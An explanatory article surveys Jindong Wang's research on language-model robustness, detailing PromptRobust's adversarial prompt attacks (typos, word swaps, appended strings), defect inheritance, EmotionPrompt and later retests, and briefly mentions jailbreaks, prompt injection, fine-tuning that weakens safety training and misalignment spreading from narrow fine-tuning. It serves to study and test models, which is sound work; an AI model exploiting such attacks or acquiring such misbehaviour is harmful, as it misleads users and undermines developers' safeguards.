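# Jindong Wang on the robustness of large language models to adversarial prompts

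## Wang's background and the 2023 study of ChatGPT's robustness

Jindong Wang is a machine learning researcher at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, who studies how AI models behave when their inputs differ from their training data. Since 2023, much of that work has been on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Wang's group has measured how much worse these models' answers get when someone misspells a word, adds an irrelevant sentence or rephrases an instruction, and has argued that the usual tests of such models are inadequate.

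A prompt is an instruction to a model to do a task, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. A sample is a single item of data for that task, here one review. The prompt contains no worked examples in a zero-shot test and a few in a few-shot test.

Wang earned a bachelor's degree from North China University of Technology in 2014 and a PhD from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2019, according to William & Mary's faculty profile *Jindong Wang*. Wang's doctoral research was on transfer learning, the study of how a model trained on one task or kind of data can do better on a related one. In 2018, according to Microsoft, Wang visited Qiang Yang's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yang had co-written a 2010 survey of transfer learning. Wang worked at Microsoft Research Asia from 2019 to 2024 and has been an assistant professor of data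 science at William & Mary since January 2025.

### From unseen domains to language models

Machine learning usually assumes that a model will face the same kind of data in use as in training. Domain generalization is the branch of the field that drops this assumption. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey of the branch by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), defines the task as learning from one or more domains, each with its own statistical relation between inputs and labels, so as to make as few errors as possible on a further domain never seen during training. In the survey's example, a model trains on sketches, cartoons and paintings, then classifies photographs. Ordinary transfer learning is easier because the learner gets some data from the target domain.

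In an experiment in the survey, plain training on the pooled domains reached an average accuracy of 81.2% on that picture dataset, and the best of six specialised methods reached only 82.0%. Three of the six did worse than plain training. Wang and colleagues suspected that results of this kind came from poor evaluation schemes, or from test domains too close to the training ones, and did not conclude that the field was useless. They also suggested investigating pretraining, the first and most general round of training on a very large dataset, citing GPT-3 as one example.

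Pretraining data drawn from much of the public internet may already cover almost every domain, and outsiders cannot check, because developers seldom publish it. Older language models could still be tested on data they had not seen. For *GLUE-X*, a benchmark that Wang co-wrote, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models on the original data from GLUE, a standard suite of English language-understanding tasks, and then tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. They evaluated 21 models, and scores fell by 20.05% on average. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62, while human annotators fell from 87.10 to 80.14, though the human figures for three of the eight tasks were provisional. Results varied widely by task. ELECTRA-large scored 94.67 on sentiment in unfamiliar reviews, above the human 92.36, but 37.85 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where people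 scored 58.98.

Yang and colleagues added that nobody had yet settled what "unseen" should mean for a system like ChatGPT. Wang's group still tried to test such a system three months after the first version of *GLUE-X*.

### Two kinds of robustness

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) ask in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, "Are large foundation models all we need for robustness?" A foundation model is a large pretrained model that others adapt to their own purposes. The paper, first posted in February 2023, covers two properties and gives a formula for each.

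Adversarial robustness is how well a model performs when someone changes an input slightly to cause an error. In the formal definition, an adversary may add any change up to a fixed size to each input, and picks the one that makes the model's error largest. The ideal model keeps this worst-case error, averaged over the dataset, as small as possible. The idea comes from image recognition, where the size of a change can be measured numerically and the change can be too faint to see. Text has no such scale, and even a typo is visible, so in practice researchers look for changes that a human reader would disregard. One item in the study asked whether a question about the best things in "Hog Kong" was equivalent to one about the best thing in Hong Kong. ChatGPT wrongly answered that it was not.

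Out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness is how well performance holds up on data of a kind not seen in training. The formula for it averages a model's error over distributions drawn from the set of all possible data distributions, with no adversary involved, and the goal is to find the model with the lowest average. A model trained on appliance reviews faces this problem when it has to judge hotel reviews.

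### What the study tested and found

All the tests were zero-shot. For adversarial inputs, the group used five tasks from AdvGLUE, a version of GLUE with typos, distracting additions and hand-written examples meant to mislead models, and the hardest part of ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. Both datasets altered the samples rather than the prompts. For OOD inputs, the group chose two datasets released in 2022, because ChatGPT's training text reportedly ran to 2021. These were a set of product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, and DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patient records. The group turned the records into dialogues between doctor and patient, and the model had to pick the most likely disease based on each dialogue.

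OpenAI offered no programming interface to ChatGPT at the time, and the service was unavailable in mainland China, where some of the authors lived. Hao Chen, a co-author in the United States, ran every ChatGPT experiment, using the 13 February 2023 version. Most of the test sets are small because of these limits. The researchers compared ChatGPT with nine other models, from the 407-million-parameter BART-L to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

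The measure for the adversarial tasks was attack success rate, where lower is better. ChatGPT had the lowest rate on all six. The last column of the table gives its lead as a number of test items.

| Task | Items | ChatGPT | Best other model | Lead in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 148 | 39.9% | 40.5% (Flan-T5) | 1 |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 78 | 18.0% | 28.2% (text-davinci-002) | 8 |
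| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 121 | 32.2% | 44.6% (text-davinci-003) | 15 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 148 | 34.5% | 38.5% (text-davinci-003) | 6 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 81 | 24.7% | 34.6% (text-davinci-003) | 8 |
| ANLI (as MNLI, written to fool models) | 1,200 | 55.3% | 57.7% (BART-L) | about 28 |

The OOD tasks used F1, a score out of 100 that rewards a model for finding the true cases of a category and avoiding false alarms. On Flipkart, ChatGPT scored 60.6, the same as DeBERTa-L, which has 435 million parameters compared with the 175 billion the authors list for ChatGPT. On DDXPlus, ChatGPT scored 20.2, compared with 19.6 for OpenAI's older model text-davinci-003 and 4.0 for guessing. In a small extra test, the models translated 30 altered English sentences into Chinese. Text-davinci-003 beat ChatGPT on all three measures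 of quality, although the authors found ChatGPT's translations readable even when the input was corrupted.

### How much weight the numbers bear

These scores describe one version of ChatGPT in one month, so they are not a guide to the models of late 2026. The study is still useful for its reasoning and for showing what its design could and could not establish at the time.

ChatGPT's leads on single tasks are mostly small. On SST-2, it and Flan-T5 differ by one review, and with 148 items chance alone could move either score by several points. Coming first on six tests is better evidence than any single margin, and it makes a real advantage over the other nine models likely. Some of those models were weak, however. GPT-J-6B and BLOOM, which is about thirty times larger, have identical scores to the decimal on seven of the eight classification tests, as would happen if both gave one fixed answer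 to every item in a set. Wang and colleagues note that they did not restrict the generative models to the permitted labels, which may have lowered those models' scores.

A more serious problem is how the paper measures attack success. By the formula in its appendix, an attack succeeds when the alteration turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. But the published percentages match error rates over the whole test set. For example, 39.9% on SST-2 is 59 wrong answers out of 148. A review therefore counts as a successful attack even if ChatGPT would have misjudged the original wording. Without scores on the unaltered text, the table shows how often models failed on difficult items, but not how much of the failure the alterations caused. The items also predate ChatGPT, so nobody had searched for the changes that would hurt it most, though the formula for adversarial robustness requires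 such a search. Changes chosen to target ChatGPT might have caused more errors.

Wang and his colleagues themselves raised the main objection to their out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. Product reviews and medical diagnosis are common subjects on the internet, so ChatGPT's training data might contain text much like the test sets. They proposed calling the sets "out-of-example" and argued that the data's later date still created some shift in distribution. This is a modest claim, because such sets test whether a model can handle new examples of a familiar kind, a much smaller shift than from cartoons to photographs. GLUE-X would have been a more demanding test, but the group ruled it out because ChatGPT might have trained on all of GLUE. Wang addresses this problem, known as data contamination, in his later work on evaluation.

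Wang and his co-authors praised ChatGPT for offering suggestions and advising a proper medical consultation, and they saw a promising future for it in computer-aided diagnosis. Its F1 score of 20.2 on 100 synthetic patients gave little support for that prediction.

### Can training cover every attack?

Wang and colleagues argued from these results that adversarial inputs are human inventions that do not occur in nature, so a model's training data might never include every possible kind, however much text it contains. They suggested that developers add known adversarial inputs to the training data and keep training on newly generated ones, which helps against the kinds of attacks already included.

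The argument is stronger for everyday errors than for deliberate attacks. Elsewhere in the same paper, Wang and his co-authors describe typos and distractions as prevalent in everyday interactions, and whatever is common in everyday writing is also common in training data. More data and better training could well reduce errors of the "Hog Kong" sort. A deliberate attacker, however, starts after training has ended, studying the finished model and searching for whatever still breaks it. Wang and his co-authors give the example of a person who adds noise to a fake news story to get it past a detector.

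Wang and his co-authors were equally cautious about the opposite hope, that scale would solve out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness. An appendix applies a standard result from learning theory, which says that a model's error on a new domain is at most the sum of its error on the training domain, the distance between the two domains, the lowest joint error any model could reach, and a term that depends on the amount of data. Very large training sets plausibly reduce the error on the training domain. They warned that this reasoning was not rigorous and could not explain why such large models do not just memorise their training data.

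They also noted that an attacker can alter the prompt as well as the sample. Wang's group examined prompt attacks later in 2023 with the benchmark PromptRobust.

### Flaws that models inherit

The paper also raised a concern about building on someone else's model. Most users cannot retrain a foundation model, so their applications inherit its defects. Wang had already co-written a 2022 paper on reducing such "defect inheritance", and the subject became a separate line of research.

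In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of errors in pretraining data by adding them deliberately. They took two large image datasets and gave 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the images a wrong label or another image's caption. They pretrained a model on each version, froze it, and trained only a simple classifier on top for each new task. On tasks where training and test data were alike, 5% or 10% noise slightly improved accuracy. On out-of-distribution tasks, where the training and test data differed, any noise reduced accuracy, and the loss grew as noise increased.

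To explain the split, the researchers examined the model's internal features, the numbers it converts each picture into. Noise spreads these features over more independent directions, which at first helps the model tell similar things apart. It also weakens the strongest direction, which transfers best to new domains. Their fix, NMTune, trains a small add-on to reshape the features, without needing the original data or access to the model's inner workings. In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern with a second model architecture, more data and tasks such as object detection. The journal version is *Impact of Noisy Supervision in Foundation Model Learning* (2025).

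A user who checks only familiar data could even prefer the flawed model. The controlled experiments are better evidence than the ChatGPT study could offer, because the researchers set the level of noise in the pretraining data. But those experiments pretrained image models. The researchers also tried NMTune on language models, but they couldn't control the noise in those models' pretraining data.

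*On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with Wang as last author, widened the idea to cover any harm that biased pretraining data causes in later use. Its examples include an image generator that was trained on a dataset containing child abuse material and could then produce it, and earlier research in which fine-tuned models inherited about half of their parent model's security weaknesses. The category is loose, because it also includes a finding that ten harmful or even harmless examples in fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, where the damage occurs after pretraining.

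Wang has continued this work at William & Mary, with $30,000 from Google for a project on "imperfect pre-training data". The project aims to correct inherited bias and noise without access to a developer's private datasets. Wang told William & Mary that the research addresses "flaws introduced during pre-training". dblp's list of Wang's publications, *Jindong Wang 0001*, includes a February 2025 paper on "bias inheritance" when developers train on text that a language model wrote. It also includes a 2024 paper on image generators, *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, whose title states its result.

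Other researchers have since studied the question in language models. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) describes experiments on models the size of GPT-2, pretrained on web text with random noise mixed in, and adopts the approach of Chen and Wang's group of tuning only on a model's extracted features. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) deals with misbehaviour that a model picks up from narrow fine-tuning and then shows in other areas. Its experiments on an artificial dataset raised the share of one type of pretraining example, a source of misaligned responses, from 32.5% to 100%. The effect was largest on the hardest task, which the model had learned least well. There, the spread of misbehaviour to other areas roughly doubled, from about 7% to 15%, while on the easiest task it stayed between 15% and 18%.

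## Adversarial prompts and the PromptRobust benchmark

In June 2023, *PromptBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested large language models with altered prompts instead of the altered samples used in the earlier ChatGPT study. Kaijie Zhu, the first author, was then an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, and Wang was the corresponding author. By July 2024 the group had renamed the benchmark PromptRobust and added GPT-4.

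### What a prompt attack is

A prompt attack is a single change to an instruction, chosen to make a model fail as often as possible across a whole dataset. The model receives a prompt P followed by a sample x, whose correct answer is y. The attacker searches a set of allowed changes, C, for the change δ that solves

max over δ in C of: average over all (x, y) of L( f([P + δ, x]), y )

where f is the model and L measures its error. An altered sample can cause only one mistake. An altered prompt goes in front of every sample, so one bad instruction can spoil thousands of answers.

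A prompt attack aims to make a model give a wrong answer on a harmless task. Two better-known kinds of attack have other aims. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, so that the model does something its user never authorised.

Zhu and colleagues meant their changes to imitate slips that ordinary users might make. But the attack tries many typos and keeps the most damaging, while people mistype more or less at random, so its results are closer to a worst case than to what happens in daily use.

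### Four levels of change

The benchmark uses seven methods at four levels. One of the original prompts is "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to", followed by a topic. The table shows how each method changed it.

| Level | Method | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | "instructorr" for "instructor", "answers" for "answer" |
| Character | DeepWordBug | "iestructor" for "instructor", "answex" for "answer" |
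| Word | TextFooler | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" |
| Word | BertAttack | "sum" for "answer" |
| Sentence | CheckList | adds the random string "KjPJJ2a7RB" |
| Sentence | StressTest | adds "and false is not true" |
| Semantic | Translation | "Compute the result of" replaces the whole instruction |

Researchers had designed the character and word methods to fool older text classifiers, and Wang's group adapted them to prompts. These methods work by changing the text and checking the results, so they need no access to a model's inner workings. To keep the meaning stable, the group required each TextFooler or BertAttack prompt to stay close to the original on an automatic measure of sentence similarity. For the semantic level, the group wanted to imitate how people from different countries phrase a request, so it had GPT-4 write ten versions of a prompt in each of six languages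 and used Google's translator to turn them back into English.

### How the group measured the damage

The July 2024 version covers eight tasks and 13 datasets, including sentiment, grammar, translation and mathematics. For each dataset, the group wrote ten prompts that state the task and ten that give the model a role, such as instructor. They used each prompt with and without three worked examples, which gave four kinds of prompt, and attacked the three best of each kind.

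Twelve prompts, seven methods, 13 datasets and five models would make 5,460 adversarial prompts. The researchers left out Vicuna and Llama 2 on four datasets where their output was meaningless, which reduced the total to 4,788. Finding one adversarial prompt took about 100 passes through the data, so they used at most 1,000 items per dataset, and generally no more than 200 for ChatGPT and GPT-4.

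Because the tasks use different scoring scales, the benchmark reports a performance drop rate (PDR), the share of the original score that a model loses:

PDR = 1 − (score with altered prompt ÷ score with original prompt)

A fall from 90% to 60% gives 1 − 60/90 = 0.33, while a fall from 60% to 30%, also 30 points, gives 1 − 30/60 = 0.50. The same drop in points therefore produces a higher value for models that start with lower scores. A negative value means the altered prompt improved performance.

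On average, the word-level methods lowered performance the most, by 31% for TextFooler and 33% for BertAttack, and the sentence-level methods lowered it the least, by 12% and 11%. Prompts with worked examples had an average PDR of 0.21, compared with about 0.33 for zero-shot prompts. Where the table gives two figures, they are for the two methods at that level, in the order used above.

| Model | Character | Word | Sentence | Semantic |
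|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.14, 0.16 | 0.04, 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.18, 0.27 | −0.02, 0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5-large | 0.09, 0.13 | 0.20, 0.21 | 0.04, 0.18 | 0.10 |
| ChatGPT | 0.14, 0.08 | 0.32, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Llama 2 | 0.67, 0.41 | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.34, 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna | 0.81, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.64, 0.29 | 0.74 |

Across all seven methods, the averages were 0.69 for Vicuna, 0.51 for Llama 2, 0.18 for ChatGPT, and 0.08 for both UL2 and GPT-4. Model size explained little of the difference, since T5-large, with 0.8 billion parameters, was about as robust as ChatGPT.

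Vicuna and Llama 2, both 13-billion-parameter open models, make the overall average score losses much larger. Across the other four models, typos lower the original score by about 7% and word swaps lower it by 21% to 25%.

### Why altered prompts fail

Zhu and colleagues scored each word's influence in two ways. One score measured how strongly the model's error responded to a tiny change in the word's internal representation, and the other measured how much the error changed when the word was deleted. With a clean prompt, the influential word in a film review might be "lazy" or "awful". After a typo in the instruction, the misspelt "Qetermine" replaced "awful" as the influential word. Added text occasionally helped by drawing the model towards the correct label.

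The group called this a shift of attention. The examples suggest that the shift caused the errors, but they cannot show that it did, because the researchers picked cases in which the clean prompt had succeeded and the altered one had failed, or the reverse.

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Jiaqian Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested why typos reduce accuracy. Models process text in chunks called tokens. A typo breaks a familiar word into unusual tokens, which then attract a large share of the model's attention. The researchers gave four small open models misspelt maths problems and replaced parts of the models' internal processing with the same parts from correctly spelt versions. Copying only the attention pattern made accuracy clearly worse in three of the four models. Copying both the attention pattern and the token content recovered 45% to 71% of the lost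 accuracy in three models, and the result for the fourth was unclear. These percentages are rough because each condition had only 100 problems, but they suggest that misdirected attention is not a sufficient explanation and that the model also has to recover what the broken word was.

Wang's group proposed four defences for future research: checking the spelling of prompts, rewording them with a second model, adding corrupted text to training data and combining several models' answers. In the 2026 experiments, neither spell-checking nor asking a model to repair the text consistently restored accuracy.

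Combining models is promising because adversarial prompts transferred poorly from one model to another. BertAttack prompts that the group built against ChatGPT lowered T5-large's score by only 5% and UL2's by 8%, while prompts built against T5-large lowered ChatGPT's by 18%. The results varied so much that some transferred prompts improved the second model's score.

### Were the models "not robust"?

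Zhu and colleagues concluded that current models "are not robust enough to adversarial prompts". The largest drops are the weakest evidence for this. Vicuna had a PDR of 0.83 on the film reviews of SST-2, but it averaged only 21% before any attack, when guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. It is much more likely that most of its replies contained no usable label than that it reversed the labels. Llama 2 started at 15% on QNLI, another two-way task.

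The paper's error analysis found both wrong labels and unusable replies, such as "None of the above choices", but does not count them. The high figures for Vicuna and Llama 2 may therefore reflect trouble with the answer format as much as with the task.

GPT-4 shows a similar pattern in an extra experiment that combined adversarial prompts with the altered samples of AdvGLUE. On the altered film reviews, it scored 64% with a clean prompt and 0% with both the BertAttack prompt and the semantic one. A model confused about the task would still get some answers right by luck, so a score of zero suggests that the scoring program did not recognise GPT-4's replies.

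Some word swaps also changed the task. In one adversarial prompt, the instruction to "choose between" positive and negative became "pause between". BertAttack's "calculate the sum" is the wrong instruction for a division problem, so a model that follows it has not shown a lack of robustness. Five people judged whether 100 adversarial prompts kept the original meaning. The reported share of acceptable prompts was at least 70% in August 2023 and at least 85% after the group retuned its methods. When the researchers removed the prompts that the judges had rejected, the average drops for the two word-level methods fell by only 0.04 each. Changed meaning is therefore a small part of the effect by the judges' standard, but the judges were lenient and accepted prompts such as "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with".

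GPT-4's low average drop of 0.08 probably understates what a direct search would have found, because the group tested it only on prompts built against ChatGPT, and such prompts transfer poorly. For the other models, the group searched for damaging changes and measured the damage on the same items, so part of each drop could be chance that would not carry over to new data. The paper also reports its headline figure inconsistently, giving the word-level drop as 39% in the introduction and 33% in the results section.

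These caveats narrow the finding. UL2, T5-large and ChatGPT could all do the tasks, but they lost accuracy when someone searched for prompt wording that would cause errors. The losses were mostly small for typos and larger for word swaps.

### The scoring objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raised a broader challenge in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They argued that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 paraphrased prompt templates, and scored most of the answers both by the usual automatic rules and with another language model as judge.

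On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates under the usual scoring rules, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. Sensitivity was also low on a mathematics benchmark whose scoring rules already recognised equivalent expressions. These results fit the below-chance scores in PromptRobust well.

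The objection does not rule out prompt attacks as a problem, however, because GPT-4o wrote the 12 templates as ordinary paraphrases, with no deliberate typos and no search for the most harmful wording. Stable averages also hid changes in individual answers. When people checked the answers, only 73% of questions had the same verdict under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

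Two 2026 papers add that model judges have the same weakness. *JudgeSense* notes that a model judge can agree with people on average and still flip its verdict on individual items when its instructions are reworded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that an equally valid rewording could reverse a comparison between two models. This is less of a problem for Hua and colleagues, whose judge only had to compare each answer with a known correct one. Their results barely changed with a second judge, and human checks agreed closely with the first.

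### Typos and paraphrases in newer models

Later work still cites the 2023 figures as a general fact about language models. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites PromptRobust for drops of roughly 20% to 33% from typos and grammatical errors, to support a prediction about how frontier legal AI will serve people without lawyers. In the 2023 paper, the 20% drop came from typos and the 33% drop from word swaps.

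Strong models have shown smaller drops in recent tests. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied a fixed set of changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the worst result in each category. Word-level changes, which here include typos and misplaced spaces, lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5 by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look weaker than it was. The open models lost at most 1.2 points from paraphrases and between 7 and 9.5 from word-level changes.

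These results fit both sides of the earlier dispute. Most models now handle fluent paraphrases well, as Hua and colleagues argued, but misspellings still lower their scores. *LANTERN* (2026) likewise reports that small typos lower performance moderately and that larger models have no consistent advantage.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found larger losses when they mistyped a tenth of the words. GPT-5.4's average over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when they replaced letters with neighbouring keys, and to 85.8% when they swapped adjacent letters. With reasoning mode on, the average fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8% respectively. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because most failures on the maths problems involved numbers, and no reader could work out the intended answer if a typo turned one digit into another.

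Both studies altered the questions as well as the instructions, so their figures are not comparable with PromptRobust's. Wang's benchmark was distinctive in searching for the most harmful change to a particular model's prompt, which neither study did.

By November 2026, researchers' concern had widened from altered wording to consistency in general. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as one original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family, they averaged 86%, and the best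 reached 92.4%.

Part of that fall would be expected from repetition alone, since four independent tries with a 97% chance of success would all succeed only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The exam therefore shows that strong models remain somewhat unreliable on simple tasks, especially with images, but it provides little evidence of how much a badly worded instruction would hurt their performance.

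### The PromptBench library

In December 2023 Wang's group turned the benchmark's code into a general tool for testing language models. *PromptBench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), again with Kaijie Zhu as first author, explains in a footnote that this much larger project kept the benchmark's old name. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the library paper in 2024, the year the original benchmark was renamed PromptRobust. Older references to "PromptBench" can therefore mean either the benchmark or the library.

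The library is a Python package. A user picks a dataset, loads a model, writes or selects a prompt, and sets the rules for reading and scoring the answers. At publication it offered 22 datasets across 12 tasks, and models from Flan-T5-large to GPT-4. It includes the seven prompt attacks and six techniques for writing better prompts, including the group's own EmotionPrompt, which adds emotional phrases. It can also generate new test questions with DyVal, another of the group's methods, and has tools for examining which words influenced an answer.

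The developers promised to actively maintain PromptBench long term. One reason they gave for building it was that an existing library, Eval-harness, did not support adversarial prompts. Romanou and colleagues extended Eval-harness to apply altered inputs for their benchmark, Brittlebench.

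## Emotional wording and cultural difference

If a meaningless string of letters can lower a model's score, some other irrelevant addition might raise it. Wang's group tested this idea in July 2023 by adding emotional sentences to prompts. In 2024 the group tried to change the cultural values that models express. Cheng Li, an intern at Microsoft Research Asia, was first author of the main papers on both subjects, and Wang was corresponding author.

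### EmotionPrompt

EmotionPrompt adds a sentence to the end of an ordinary prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 11 such additions in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. The best known is "This is very important to my career." Others include "You'd better be sure" and "Embrace challenges as opportunities for growth."

The group drew on three ideas from psychology. The sentence about the user's career came from self-monitoring, which means adjusting one's behaviour to how other people will see it. The encouragement came from social cognitive theory, which holds that people try harder when they believe they can succeed. The group linked phrases such as "take another look" to cognitive emotion regulation, which includes learning to see a difficulty more positively. These theories are about people, so only experiments could show whether they apply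 to language models.

Some of the additions do more than appeal to emotion. One asks the model for a confidence score between 0 and 1. Another combines three of the sentences and, in the version for film reviews, also asks the model to give reasons for its answer. This combination did best on the harder of the two benchmarks, where the career sentence did poorly.

The researchers tested six models, from Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction benchmark and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They scored Instruction Induction by accuracy and BIG-Bench on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance. They added the sentences to prompts written by people and to prompts from APE, a method in which a language model writes the prompt.

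Li and colleagues reported relative gains of 8.00% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench. The table gives the underlying scores, averaged over the six models.

| Test | Prompt writer | Original | Mean of 11 additions | Best of 11 | Relative gain of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, zero-shot | People | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, few-shot | People | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 9.2% |
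| Instruction Induction, zero-shot | APE | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 7.4% |
| Instruction Induction, few-shot | APE | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 8.4% |
| BIG-Bench, zero-shot | People | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 17% |
| BIG-Bench, zero-shot | APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 213% |

The headline figures, 8.00% and 115%, are the averages of the last column for each benchmark, so they describe the best of 11 additions, chosen after the scores were known. The best of 11 would probably beat the original prompt even if the sentences only added noise to the scores. With human-written prompts, a typical addition raised the zero-shot score on Instruction Induction by a third of a point overall, but it lowered the scores of GPT-4, BLOOM and Flan-T5-Large.

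The 115% figure is also large mostly because the APE prompts had a very low starting score. Even with the best emotional addition, they scored 7.47, less than the plain human-written prompts.

For open-ended writing, the group had GPT-4 answer 30 questions with and without emotional wording in the prompt. The 106 participants, mostly students, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. Answers to the emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher on average and did worse on only two questions. This is the paper's most favourable evidence, but everyone rated the same 30 pairs of answers. Having many raters makes those scores more reliable, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4's answers would vary if it wrote them again.

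The group also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and reported average gains of 19 percentage points in truthfulness and 12 in informativeness, again using the best addition for each model and measure. The two measures need to be read together because a model can give answers that count as true by refusing to commit itself to anything. When the prompt included "Are you sure that's your final answer?" and a suggestion to take another look, 100% of Vicuna's answers counted as true and none as informative.

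### Emotion as an attack

Wang's group extended the work to pictures as well as text in research presented at a 2024 machine learning conference. EmotionAttack reverses the method by giving a model emotional material meant to harm its performance, and the researchers found that it did so on language understanding, reasoning and text generation tasks. With EmotionDecode, they tried to explain both effects by looking inside the model, and compared the mechanism to dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward.

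The comparison is loose. A useful change in a model's internal state would help explain a higher score after encouraging sentences, but any other useful phrase might cause such a change. *NegativePrompt* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which Jindong Wang co-wrote, also presents negative emotional wording as a way to improve performance. If negative wording can both help and harm, its emotional tone alone does not explain the result.

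### Understanding or sensitivity to wording?

Li and colleagues concluded from the first study that language models understand emotional stimuli. To support this, they measured how strongly each word influenced the output of Flan-T5-Large. On four of eight tasks, positive words such as "confidence" and "success" accounted for more than half of the influence. But the model's average zero-shot accuracy on Instruction Induction fell from 25.25 to 22.93 with emotional stimuli in the prompts.

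A better test would compare each emotional sentence with a neutral one of similar length. The study's three baselines were the original prompt, "Let's think step by step" and the APE prompts, so it could not separate the effect of emotion from that of extra text. PromptRobust had already shown that even irrelevant text sometimes helps.

There is now stronger evidence that models represent emotion internally. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), which questions what it means to call such emotions "functional", describes 171 of these representations. They track a conversation's emotional tone and causally influence the model's output, though the Anthropic researchers do not claim that Claude feels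 anything. A model may therefore register that a user is anxious about a career, but this does not establish whether it then answers more accurately.

### Does the effect survive in newer models?

The most direct retest comes from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tried eight prompt additions on five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini. One was "This is very important to my career!" Others offered a $1,000 tip or threatened to punch the model. The researchers used 198 science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, and asked each question 25 times.

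They found no meaningful overall benefit. Only five of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant on GPQA, and only ten of 40 on MMLU-Pro. The career sentence made a significant difference on GPQA for just one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only by four percentage points. A story about a mother with cancer raised the same model's MMLU-Pro score by nearly ten points, but the other models did not show that gain.

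One of the threats was an email saying that the model would be shut down if it failed. It sharply lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of both Gemini models because they responded to the email instead of the question. An emotional message can therefore lower a model's score just by distracting it, which may also explain some of EmotionAttack's effect.

Scores on single questions rose by up to 36 points and fell by up to 35. Some of the largest swings may be due to chance, since each question was tried 25 times and there were many comparisons. An earlier report from the same group, *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), also found that politeness sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and that there is no reliable way to predict which.

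In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy barely changed in most cases. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.0% without the sentence and between 94.6% and 95.4% with it. When the researchers paraphrased the question itself, accuracy fell to between 88.4% and 93.5%, although paraphrasing can also remove details needed to solve a problem.

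The effects of emotional wording varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question, which gave modest but more consistent gains. Stronger wording made little difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people worked much like those written by GPT-4o.

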